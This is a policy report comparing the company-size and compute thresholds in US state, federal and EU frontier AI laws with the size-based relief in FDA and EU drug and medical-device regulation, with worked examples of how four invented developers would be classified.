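# Medical-device and drug regulation as a precedent for size thresholds in frontier AI rules

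## Size thresholds in AI rules and the comparison with medicine

A size threshold is a level of computing power, revenue, spending or staff above which the law places heavier duties on a firm. Several laws and bills on artificial intelligence (AI) now contain one, including California's SB 53 (2025) and the FRONTIER Act. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a policy blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), counts three US states with statutes on the safety of the most advanced models. Giving different groups of firms or products different legal duties is called tiering. Governments have tiered drug and medical-device rules for decades, and people who design AI rules often look to them for a model. When the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on telecommunications policy, asked the public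 how to hold AI developers accountable, several respondents pointed to medical regulation. NTIA's *Food and Drug Regulation* (2024) records one proposal to sort AI products by risk, as medical devices are, and place the heaviest controls on the riskiest.

### Fixed costs and dangerous products

Safety work has fixed costs, because a company has to write the risk assessment, run the tests and keep the records whether it has thirty employees or thirty thousand. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites an estimate that compliance with the European Union's AI Act can cost up to €400,000 for some types of system. €400,000 is 40% of the annual budget of a firm that spends €1 million a year, but 0.04% for a firm that spends €1 billion.

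The EU's general data-protection law gives some idea of the effect, because it binds small firms as well as large ones. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reviews studies of the law and reports modest average costs. One study found a 2.1% fall in technology firms' profits, and another found a rise of 0.1 to 0.6% in production costs. The finding that small firms bore the cost, while large ones gained from the concentration that followed, is better supported. Data protection is very different from testing a model for catastrophic risk, so the size of these effects may not carry over, but the burden should still fall more heavily on small firms wherever a duty costs every firm roughly the same amount. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), however, treats the claim that compliance kills startups as an allegation, part of a wider argument for trading safety oversight for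 speed.

None of this makes a small firm's product any safer. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at Governor Gavin Newsom's request, cites the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that small organisations can build hugely influential and potentially risky models. It adds that even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may look small by a conventional measure such as headcount. The California legislature opens SB 53 (reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025)) with findings that include the aim of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The legislature also acknowledges there that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that further legislation may then be necessary.

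### Training compute and frontier models

The most common measure in AI rules is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A chip's speed, by contrast, is the number of operations it performs per second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip, rated at 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. Reaching 10^26 operations would therefore take about 530,000 chip-weeks, or roughly 10,000 such chips running at full rated speed for a year.

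SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, and a frontier developer as a firm that has trained one or begun to. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, used the same number for its reporting duties. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25, a tenth as high.

Rules and researchers differ on which training compute should count toward a threshold. SB 53 includes any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, which adjust how a finished model behaves. Heim and Koessler advised counting only the main training run, since later rounds usually added about 1%. A year later Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, reported industry estimates that later training made up 10 to 20% of the total, and many observers expected that share to grow. At 10 to 20%, the decision to include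 later training can determine whether a model near the threshold is covered.

The legal meaning of "frontier" also differs from the everyday one. Toner and Fist, summarising a series of expert workshops, distinguish two senses of the word. It can mean models at the current cutting edge, which change as the field advances, or models above some level of riskiness, which come to include systems far behind the best. A fixed compute threshold works like the second sense, because a training run that once set a record still exceeds the threshold when runs of that size become ordinary. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) prefers to define a frontier system by performance, as one no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of tests, but acknowledges that thresholds of compute, revenue and spending are more common in regulation.

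Rules use training compute as a stand-in for risk largely because it can be known early. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, as the California report points out, whereas tests of what the model can do have to wait until the model exists, and its effect on the public appears only after release. Some duties, such as protecting a model from theft during training, have to apply before anybody knows how dangerous the model will be. Outsiders can also check compute, because the companies that run data centres can see how much of it a customer uses.

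More training compute tends to lower a model's loss, the measure of its prediction errors, and lower loss tends to go with greater capability. Greater capability tends to mean more harm if someone misuses the model or if it fails while many people depend on it. Each of these correlations is imperfect, and Heim and Koessler conclude that compute is only a very crude proxy for risk, suitable as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. The California report reaches much the same conclusion. Ball and Ramakrishnan would replace compute as the trigger with a firm's annual spending on AI research and development, with $1 billion as an illustrative figure.

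A second attraction of compute, easily confused with the first, is that it tracks how much a developer spends. Heim and Koessler estimate that a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million and one of 10^25 about $7 million, counting only the chips for the final run, not staff or experiments. Toner and Fist note that rules aimed at the most compute-intensive models would automatically exempt smaller developers. A compute threshold therefore appears to identify both the dangerous models and the firms that can afford to comply.

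Those two justifications can conflict. A poor firm with a dangerous model should bear a heavy duty if the reason for the duty is risk, but not if the reason is ability to pay. Legislators did not have to choose between them while only rich companies could afford the largest training runs and only those runs produced the most capable models. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes that period as one of relative transparency, predictability and centralisation, which made the regulator's task easier. Falling chip prices and more efficient training methods are making it possible for poorer firms to train highly capable models, so duties based on risk and duties based on ability to pay would increasingly fall on different firms.

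### The medical regulators

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees both drugs and medical devices. It reviews products for safety and effectiveness, inspects factories and watches for problems once a product is on sale. In a fact sheet, the FDA (2024) distinguishes two kinds of permission. An "approved" product is one whose benefits the agency has judged to outweigh its known and potential risks for the intended use. A "cleared" device is one that has been shown to be substantially equivalent to a device already legally on the market. According to the fact sheet, the FDA approves products, not the companies that make them, which matters for any comparison with AI law.

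The European Medicines Agency (EMA) evaluates medicines for the EU, but member states regulate medical devices, and the EMA has only a limited role. A device maker goes to a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state. EMA's *Medical devices* explains that the notified body usually audits the manufacturer's quality system and, for some types of device, reviews technical evidence on safety and performance. A device that passes can carry the CE mark. Unlike medicines, devices need only this conformity assessment before sale, not authorisation from a public regulator (European Commission, 2012). Most of the lowest-risk devices don't need a notified body's assessment. EUPATI's *Notified Bodies and Conformity assessment*, a guide for patients, lists classes IIa, IIb and III as the ones that need a notified body's approval.

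Broadly, a medical product is a drug if it acts on the body by chemical, immunological or metabolic means, and a device if it achieves its main purpose some other way. Devices vary widely, and the FDA's examples include tongue depressors, contact lenses, programmable pacemakers, surgical robots, pregnancy tests and mobile applications that deliver therapy. Some products combine the two, such as a device that contains a medicine, and the EU regulation on devices assigns these to either device law or medicines law.

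European rules for devices and medicines are changing, so anyone who cites them as a precedent has to say which version they mean. The European Commission's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) proposes to simplify the device rules and reduce their burden. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that Parliament would vote on simplification in December 2026. Euronews' *European Parliament approves new EU medicines rules* (2026) reported on 25 November that Parliament had approved new rules for medicines.

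### What a tier can follow

The word "tiering" covers arrangements with quite different purposes. Medicine offers at least four.

Rules can set tiers by the size of the firm. The FDA, for example, charges qualifying small device makers a reduced fee for reviewing an application. The reduction depends on the company's income, so a larger company would pay the full fee for the same device.

The strictness of regulation can depend on the hazard of the product. US law sorts medical devices into classes I, II and III, with controls that increase from one class to the next, regardless of the maker's size. An implantable pacemaker built by a ten-person startup is in class III, and tongue depressors sold by a multinational are in class I.

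A third basis is the number of patients served. An orphan device is for a rare condition, which may have too few patients for a large trial. In the EU, expert panels advise manufacturers and notified bodies on whether a high-risk device has orphan status and on how to evaluate it clinically. This basis is separate from company size, since a company of any size can make a device for a few patients or for millions.

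Finally, a tier can depend on how much evidence has been gathered. A new drug normally goes first to a small group of trial participants, then to larger groups, and to the general public only after the results are in. Regulators allow wider use as the evidence accumulates, regardless of the developer's size.

| Basis of the tier | Medical example | Nearest measure for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the firm | Lower FDA review fees for small device makers | Revenue, staff, total spending |
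| Hazard of the product | Device classes I, II and III | Tests for dangerous capabilities, with training compute as a stand-in |
| Number of patients served | Orphan devices for rare conditions | Number of users |
| Stage of the evidence | Clinical trials that admit more people at each phase | Release to a few testers before the public |

The comparison is inexact in places. In medicine, a small number of patients can justify a more flexible approach to evidence because the evidence is hard to collect, whereas under the EU's Digital Services Act, the California report's example of a threshold based on impact, a large number of users (45 million a month) brings heavier duties because more people could be hurt. Training compute also does not fit neatly in any row. It is a fact about one product that legislators use to infer hazard, but it is also a cost, so it reflects something about the firm.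 Medicine has no obvious equivalent, since a drug's legal category does not depend on what its maker spent to develop it.

The California report recommends choosing a measure that fits the rule's purpose. Headcount or revenue may be appropriate for a rule meant to encourage startups, but if the aim is to prevent misuse of a dangerous capability, the results of tests for that capability are a better guide. In practice, a single compute or revenue threshold often has to serve both purposes.

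### Two questions for the precedent

An exemption from testing for small drug or device companies would be a close precedent for an AI law that spares smaller developers a risk assessment. Reduced fees, longer deadlines and free advice are weaker precedents, because they help a small company without changing what it must prove about its product. Ball and Ramakrishnan give a reason to doubt that drug law contains many such exemptions. In their account, pharmaceutical rules attach to individual products, whereas financial regulation often attaches to institutions and varies with their size. They regard finance as the better model for AI, because a drug's maker rarely does anything after production that makes the drug riskier, while a widely used AI system needs continuous monitoring. Others find the medical comparison more useful. *Certified Safe* (2024), for example, draws on the FDA in proposing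 that advanced AI models should need a regulator's approval.

The second question is whether the failures of medicine's tiers carry over to AI. An exemption meant for small-scale work may end up covering mass production, and a firm that wins early permission on limited evidence may be slow to supply the rest. Whether a failure carries over depends on its cause. Any lighter tier gives firms a reason to stay in it, so failures caused by that incentive could appear in any industry. Failures caused by the way pharmacies prepare medicines might have no counterpart in software.

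Several kinds of evidence bear on these questions, and each has a gap that the others have to fill. Statutes and agency rules establish what a firm of a given size must do, but not whether it complies or whether patients are safer as a result. Economic theory can identify the conditions under which exempting small firms does more good than harm, but cannot establish whether those conditions hold. Statistical studies measure how firms respond to heavier and lighter rules, but they often measure new products or investment, which are easier to count than injuries avoided. Case histories trace a failure from cause to injury in more detail than statistics can, but people write them because something went wrong, so they are a poor guide to how often failures occur.

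All of that evidence comes from outside AI. Judging how well compute, revenue or spending identifies dangerous models requires measurements of AI models and their developers, and those measurements go out of date quickly. Even if medicine had a lighter tier for small firms that worked perfectly, it would support a revenue threshold in AI law only to the extent that AI developers with low revenue build less dangerous models.

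## Which duties depend on developer size in AI law

American frontier AI rules apply only to companies that have begun to train a model using more than 10^26 operations, regardless of the company's wealth. Among those companies, revenue (and, in a proposed federal bill, spending) determines how many additional duties each one has. The EU's AI Act applies its lower compute threshold to the model alone, so a developer's size affects only the details of compliance.

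### California, New York and Illinois

California legislated first, and the other two states adopted its thresholds. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which Governor Newsom approved on September 29, 2025, divides frontier developers into two tiers. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. All other frontier developers are in the second tier, here called the basic tier.

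Developers in both tiers must publish a short transparency report when they release a new frontier model. It covers the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A developer also may not punish employees whose job is to deal with safety incidents for reporting such a risk. None of these duties requires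 a developer in the basic tier to test its model.

A large frontier developer must also write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework. The framework describes how the developer decides which capabilities would be dangerous, checks its models for them, protects unreleased models from theft and uses outside evaluators. The developer must review the framework every year and summarise its risk assessments in each transparency report. It must normally send the state a summary every three months of the risks from its internal use of its models, and it must give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns.

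The tiers also differ in enforcement. SB 53 provides for civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, only against large frontier developers. A smaller developer that failed to publish its report would break the law, but the Attorney General could not seek a fine under the penalty section. The developer's employees could still sue over retaliation.

New York adopted the same thresholds after amending its original law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, and an amendment on March 27, 2026, according to the client alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original act applied to models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that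 the amendment replaced the model-cost threshold with California's threshold for company revenue. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

Most of the amended text closely matches California's, including the limit on who can face the main penalties. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which contains the amendment, adds a registration duty for large frontier developers. They must file a statement naming their main owners, renew it every two years and pay a share of the state's cost of administering the law. Accredited New York universities are exempt when they do academic research. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* still listed that date on November 10, 2026. Two further bills in the state senate concern only large frontier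 developers. *Senate Bill 10456* (2026) would set minimum standards for their frameworks, and a companion proposal deals with third-party verification.

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on July 6, 2026, as Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois. Lawmakers there estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the US AI market. The thresholds are again 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue, according to McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight*. The law adds a new requirement that developers hire an independent third party to audit their compliance each year, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the framework and audit duties for large developers begin on January 1, 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

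Lawyers disagree about how uniform the three state laws are. Davis Wright Tremaine calls them substantially harmonised and a de facto national standard, while Levi and colleagues describe an emerging patchwork. Both descriptions are partly right, because a developer can work out its tier once and use the answer in all three states, but its duties in that tier vary by state.

### How California's revenue threshold rose

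SB 1047, the 2024 bill that Newsom vetoed, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train, regardless of the developer's revenue. A new state board could have updated that scope. In his veto message, Newsom objected that focusing on the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous.

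SB 53 also began with a threshold based on compute alone. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on July 16, 2025, set out amendments that added annual revenue of $100 million to the definition of a large developer. The stated purpose was to avoid overburdening smaller startups. That version of the bill had no basic tier, so a startup with revenue below $100 million would have had no duties under it, even if it had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.

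The July version also let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation, by January 2027 and every year after. But the Attorney General could not extend the definition to poorer developers, or to developers well behind the frontier, without a new law. If the Attorney General found that those developers might create substantial catastrophic risk, the bill required a proposal to the legislature. BSA, a software trade association, opposed the bill's general approach in August, arguing that the bill should address high-risk uses instead of regulating foundation models broadly.

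In September the legislature raised the revenue threshold to $500 million and removed the Attorney General's power. The committee's September analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), lists both among several changes made "to address opposition concerns". The other changes included dropping the independent audits that were to start in 2030 and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The $500 million threshold therefore seems to reflect a political bargain more than any calculation about which firms build dangerous models.

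Those amendments reduced the duties of some developers but added duties for others, because they also created the basic tier. A frontier developer with $200 million in revenue avoided the heavier duties, but one with $60 million, which the July version would not have covered, now has to publish a report and disclose incidents.

California's Department of Technology now advises the legislature on the definitions instead of the Attorney General. Its first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027, with new ones every year, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The department took public comments until June 1, 2026, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. It must consider how early a firm can know that a definition covers it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify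 the answer. The department can recommend lower thresholds or different measures, but only the legislature can adopt them.

### The EU's presumption of systemic risk

The AI Act also has two tiers of duties for general-purpose models. Providers (developers that put a model on the EU market) must generally keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses "systemic risk", the provider must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine model providers in August 2026.

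Under Article 51, a model is presumed to belong in the heavier tier once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations. The provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks, but it can argue that, because of a specific characteristic, its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Commission then accepts or rejects the argument. Under SB 53, a model trained with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier model, and its developer cannot change that classification by proving the model harmless.

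The Commission can also place a model below 10^25 operations in the heavier tier. According to the California committee's September analysis, the Commission may consider the number of parameters, the size of the dataset, energy use, test results and the model's reach, one marker of which is 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can alert the Commission to models that the numerical threshold misses. The Commission may also raise or lower the threshold through a delegated act.

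Many companies modify someone else's model instead of training their own from scratch. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat such a company as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. For an original of 1.2 × 10^26 operations, that means more than 4 × 10^25. If the company cannot find or estimate the figure for a systemic-risk model, the guidelines substitute a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. Ordinary fine-tuning takes far less than either amount. SB 53 has a similar effect. A frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold, so a startup that lightly fine-tunes another company's giant model does not become one.

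The AI Act takes company size into account mostly through concessions to small and medium-sized enterprises, which EU law defines as firms with fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. The concessions include simpler documentation and lower caps on some fines. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025, extends several of them to "small mid-caps", firms with fewer than 750 staff and at most €150 million in turnover or €129 million in assets. Most of this relief concerns AI systems for high-risk uses such as hiring. The Act's preamble also calls for simplified ways for small model developers to comply, but a small company with a systemic-risk model must still evaluate it and reduce its risks.

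### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) in the U.S. House. The bill, whose text dates from July 2026, is not yet law. It keeps California's threshold of 10^26 operations for defining a frontier model but divides developers into three tiers instead of two. The duties are cumulative, so a very large frontier developer also has the duties of the two tiers below it.

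| Tier | Test | Duties the tier adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency report for each new model; reports of critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over 36 months | Published safety framework; yearly independent audit; regular summaries of risks from internal use; registration and fees |
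| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over 36 months | Ongoing assessment of its safeguards by a federally licensed organisation, with a report at least every six months |

The duties in the basic tier resemble California's, but the federal bill has stronger enforcement. Any frontier developer that breaks the transparency and reporting rules could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend or restrict any frontier developer's work on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, regardless of the developer's revenue or spending.

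At the large tier, the developer's framework would have to meet minimum requirements set by a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. SB 53 lists topics for the framework to cover but leaves the standards to the developer. The FRONTIER Act also requires a yearly audit of whether the developer has followed its own framework, conducted by an independent third party with no financial interest in the developer.

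For developers in the very large tier, an independent verification organisation licensed by the Under Secretary would also judge whether the framework and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels" of risk mitigation. The bill defines these as levels at which a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is close to the standard the FDA applies when it approves a drug. However, a company needs the FDA's approval to sell a drug, whereas under the bill a developer could release a model without the verifier's permission.

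If a report finds weaknesses, the developer would then have 14 days to describe what it has done or plans to do about them, and the verifier would give an opinion on whether the response is adequate. The Under Secretary's regulations would specify when corrective action is mandatory. If the verifier concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary, who could issue an emergency order.

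A developer must meet both a revenue threshold and a spending threshold to enter either of the higher tiers. A laboratory that raised $20 billion from investors, spent it all on training and sold nothing would stay in the basic tier, which requires transparency reports. It would also be in the basic tier in California, where spending does not count. The combined test therefore keeps companies without revenue out of the higher tiers, but it also exempts a well-funded laboratory that keeps its most capable models for its own use.

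The bill counts spending on AI development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation, however the company accounts for it. The list does not include running a finished model for customers. A company that uses the same data centre for training and for serving customers would presumably have to divide the cost between them, and how it does so could determine its tier.

### Affiliates and the 36-month look-back

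An affiliate rule stops a company from avoiding a tier by placing its AI work in a small subsidiary. SB 53 adds the developer's revenue to that of any person that controls it, is controlled by it, or is under common control with it, "directly or indirectly". A laboratory with no sales of its own is therefore a large frontier developer if its parent earns $600 million a year. The revenue of a minority investor without control doesn't count, however much it has invested. New York uses the same definition, as does a May Senate amendment to Illinois SB 315 (Illinois General Assembly, 2026).

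The FRONTIER Act's affiliate rule covers spending as well as revenue, but its wording is narrower. The bill defines an affiliate as an entity that controls, is controlled by, or is under common control with another entity "through an intermediary". Read literally, this would exclude a parent that owns a developer directly. That is probably a drafting mistake, because it would defeat the rule's purpose, but as written it would give companies a reason to own developers directly.

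California measures revenue over the preceding calendar year, so a developer whose sales pass $500 million in February doesn't become large until the following January. The FRONTIER Act would measure revenue and spending on the first day of every month, over the previous 36 months. A newly large developer would then have 90 days to publish its framework, or until a year after enactment if that is later.

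For example, suppose a frontier developer with enough revenue begins spending $50 million a month on AI. After 20 months its total reaches $1 billion, and it becomes large on the first day of month 21. If it then stops spending, it doesn't leave the tier immediately, because all 20 months of spending stay in the window until the end of month 36. Its total first falls below $1 billion at the count on the first day of month 38. A developer can't leave the tier by delaying one large purchase until after New Year, as it might if the bill used a single calendar year.

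The 36-month window also makes the dollar figures look higher than they are. Revenue of $50 million over 36 months is about $16.7 million a year, one-thirtieth of California's $500 million threshold. The $5 billion for a very large frontier developer is about $1.7 billion a year. At the large tier, the spending requirement will usually matter more than revenue. The required $1 billion is about 14 times what Heim and Koessler estimated for the chips in a single training run of 10^26 operations.

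### Raising the thresholds but not lowering them

The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise any of its thresholds for number of operations, revenue or spending by regulation. The Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds at least every two years, decide whether an increase is warranted and publish the reasons. A change could take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. The bill does not let the Under Secretary lower a threshold below its original level, so that would take an act of Congress.

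The Under Secretary has no authority to lower the compute threshold, even when the criteria for setting thresholds support doing so. The Under Secretary must set each threshold at the level that best covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leaves out those that don't, taking account of advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency. Inflation is a reason to raise the dollar thresholds, and a finding that many models above 10^26 operations are harmless would be a reason to raise the compute threshold. But if better algorithms allow a developer to build an equally dangerous model with 3 × 10^25 operations, the criteria support a lower compute threshold.

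New York's regulator has wide authority to make rules and can add reporting requirements, but the New York amendment doesn't mention changing the thresholds. The regulator can only recommend updates to the law, in a yearly report that starts in 2028. Of the regulators discussed here, only the European Commission can both raise and lower a compute threshold without new legislation. It does this through a delegated act, which the European Parliament and the Council can object to.

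### Four invented developers

The following examples show the effect of these rules on four imaginary developers, A, B, C and D. Each has had constant annual revenue for three years, has no affiliates and offers its largest model in California and the EU.

| Developer | Annual revenue | AI spending over 36 months | Largest model (operations) | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
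| A | $20 billion | $30 billion | 3 × 10^26 | Large | Very large | Presumed systemic risk |
| B | $60 million | $2 billion | 2 × 10^26 | Basic tier | Large | Presumed systemic risk |
| C | $10 million | $400 million | 1.2 × 10^26 | Basic tier | Basic tier | Presumed systemic risk |
| D | $2 billion | $3 billion | 8 × 10^25 | Not covered | Not covered | Presumed systemic risk |

Developer A is in the top tier everywhere. Its revenue over 36 months is $60 billion, twelve times the FRONTIER Act's threshold for a very large developer, and its spending is three times the spending threshold.

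Which law applies matters most for B. In California, its $60 million in revenue is far below the $500 million threshold, so it publishes a short report and needs no framework. The FRONTIER Act counts B's revenue over 36 months, which comes to $180 million and, together with $2 billion of spending, makes it a large developer. B would have to publish a framework that meets federal standards, undergo an annual audit and register. It has little revenue to cover these fixed costs, but if it can spend $2 billion on AI, it can presumably afford an auditor.

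C would remain in the basic tier under the federal bill because it has $30 million in revenue over 36 months and well under $1 billion in spending. If A bought a controlling stake in C through a holding company, C would become very large under the FRONTIER Act and large in California, although its model would be no more dangerous than before. In the EU, C might qualify for some concessions to small companies, but its model is twelve times over the threshold for systemic risk, so the main duties would still apply.

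D earns over thirty times as much as B, but it has no duties under either American text because its largest model used fewer than 10^26 operations. That model used eight times the EU threshold. New York and Illinois would classify all four developers the same way California does because their thresholds are the same.

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so D would cross the threshold if it used just over 2 × 10^25 more operations on its model, about a quarter of what it has already used. It would then skip the basic tier and become a large frontier developer under both. In California, D would also become one by starting to train a bigger model, because a developer only has to intend to use enough computing power to cross the threshold.

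Until then, the FRONTIER Act would also shield D from state rules. The bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws this clause targets. For this purpose, however, the bill defines an AI developer as anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, with no minimum size, so California could not respond to more efficient training by lowering its own threshold to 5 × 10^25 operations and requiring D to publish a safety framework.

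## What medical law varies with the size of the firm

In drug and device law, a small company mostly gets a discount, advice or a later deadline. To sell a new drug or a high-risk device, it has to supply the same kinds of evidence as a large company. The clearest exception is that the FDA has excused small pharmacies from some checks on suspect medicines until November 2027. Other exemptions allow weaker evidence or waive approval, but they depend on how many patients have a disease or how many units a company makes, so a multinational can use them too.

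### Discounts on review fees

The FDA charges companies for reviewing their applications. *Reduced or Waived Medical Device User Fees* lists the relief available to device makers at three levels of annual sales. A company with gross receipts of $100 million or less pays a reduced fee for most applications. At $30 million or less, it pays nothing for its first premarket approval application, the kind the riskiest devices normally need. At $1 million or less, it can ask the FDA to waive its annual registration fee, but only if it has paid the fee in an earlier year and can prove financial hardship. The FDA currently accepts only active bankruptcy as proof of hardship.

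The FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)* lists the fees for fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. A 510(k) is the notice a company files to have a device cleared as equivalent to one already on sale. A De Novo request is for a new type of device with no such equivalent.

| Fee | Standard | Small business |
|---|---|---|
| Premarket approval application | $636,732 | $159,183 |
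| De Novo request | $191,020 | $47,755 |
| 510(k) notice | $28,653 | $7,163 |
| Annual registration | $13,785 | No reduction |

The registration fee is the hardest on very small firms. It equals almost 7% of sales for a company that sells $200,000 worth of devices a year. It also rose by 21% from fiscal 2026, about twice as fast as the application fees.

Crossing the $100 million threshold costs a company relatively little. If its receipts grow from $100 million to $101 million, its next premarket approval application costs $477,549 more, less than 0.5% of its receipts. The tests and trial results in the application have to meet the same standard either way.

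Under the FDA's affiliate rule, which applies to all three levels, an applicant's receipts include those of every business, American or foreign, that controls it, that it controls, or that shares a controlling owner with it. The power to control is enough, even if nobody uses it. The definition covers control "directly or indirectly". The FRONTIER Act's affiliate rule, read literally, appears to miss a direct parent, and the FDA's wording would close that gap.

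A device maker also has to prove that it is small to get the discount. It sends the FDA signed tax returns for itself and its American affiliates, and a certificate from the national tax authority for each foreign affiliate. Its status expires at the end of the fiscal year. A company that applies for review before the FDA has confirmed its status pays the full fee and gets no refund.

Buying a small company doesn't transfer its fee discount to the buyer, and it can end the buyer's own fee waiver. In an example from the FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Small Business Qualification and Determination* (2025), a business that has never filed a premarket approval application buys a company that has, and can no longer claim the waiver for a first application.

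These rules define a firm's size by its sales, not its wealth. A device startup that has raised $500 million from investors and sold nothing would qualify as small, just as an AI laboratory with no revenue stays in California's basic tier. Treating a rich device startup as small costs the FDA at most $636,732 in fees on the startup's first premarket approval application, whereas California's rule lets a well-funded AI developer avoid writing a safety framework.

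Drug law measures a firm's size by headcount. The FDA waives the fee for a business's first drug application if the business and its affiliates have fewer than 500 employees in total, according to its page *I own a small pharmaceutical business*. The fee for an application that needs clinical data is $4,600,753 in fiscal 2027, according to the agency's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*. A firm with 500 employees would therefore pay about $9,200 per employee for a first application that a firm with 499 could file for free. The smaller firm would pay the normal fee for every later application.

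Once a drug is approved, its owner generally owes an annual programme fee of $416,857 for each product. The first-application waiver doesn't cover this fee, but the FDA can waive fees that would be a significant barrier to innovation because a company's resources are limited. The Federal Register's *Medical Device User Fee Rates for Fiscal Year 2024* (2023) lists a separate scale for generic-drug applicants, with different programme fees for large, medium-sized and small companies.

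Even the drug waiver covers only a small part of the cost of getting a drug approved. Clinical trials usually cost many times the application fee, and small companies get no discount on them for their size.

### Advice for small companies

The European Medicines Agency has run an office for small and medium-sized enterprises since 2005. A company that registers with it can ask how the procedures work, meet agency staff to discuss its plans and get help translating product information into the EU's languages. Registered companies also qualify for lower fees or later payment. In the United States, the FDA's Division of Industry and Consumer Education answers questions from device makers, including those seeking small-business status.

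None of this changes what a medicine's developer must prove. Advice may even improve the evidence. Large companies employ specialists who already know which trial the regulator expects, and a company without them is less likely to run the wrong trial if it learns this early.

The details in Europe may change. The EU's new medicines legislation enters into force on December 23, 2026, according to *EU's new pharmaceutical legislation to enter into force this month* (2026) from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals.

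### Later deadlines for small pharmacies

The Drug Supply Chain Security Act of 2013 requires American companies to trace prescription drugs from the factory to the pharmacy. Under its final set of rules, sellers and buyers must exchange electronic data on each package. A pharmacist can then check whether a suspicious package matches one the manufacturer made, and an official can trace it back through its previous owners.

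Those rules took effect on November 27, 2023, but the FDA gave everyone another year to get their systems working. It then exempted eligible manufacturers until May 2025, wholesalers until August 2025 and larger pharmacies until November 2025. Small pharmacies had until November 27, 2026.

On August 6, 2026, the FDA extended the exemption for small pharmacies to November 27, 2027, according to *A Refill on Relief*, an alert from the law firm ArentFox Schiff. Small pharmacies will therefore have had two years longer than large ones to comply, and four years after the rules took effect.

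A pharmacy qualifies for the exemption if the company that owns it has 25 or fewer full-time pharmacists and pharmacy technicians, according to the FDA's *Exemptions under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act*. A large chain's branch with four pharmacists doesn't qualify, because the FDA counts staff across the whole company. It leaves out cashiers and other workers, so an independent pharmacy with 20 pharmacists and technicians and 30 other employees qualifies. The statute refers to 25 or fewer full-time employees, without limiting the count to pharmacists and technicians.

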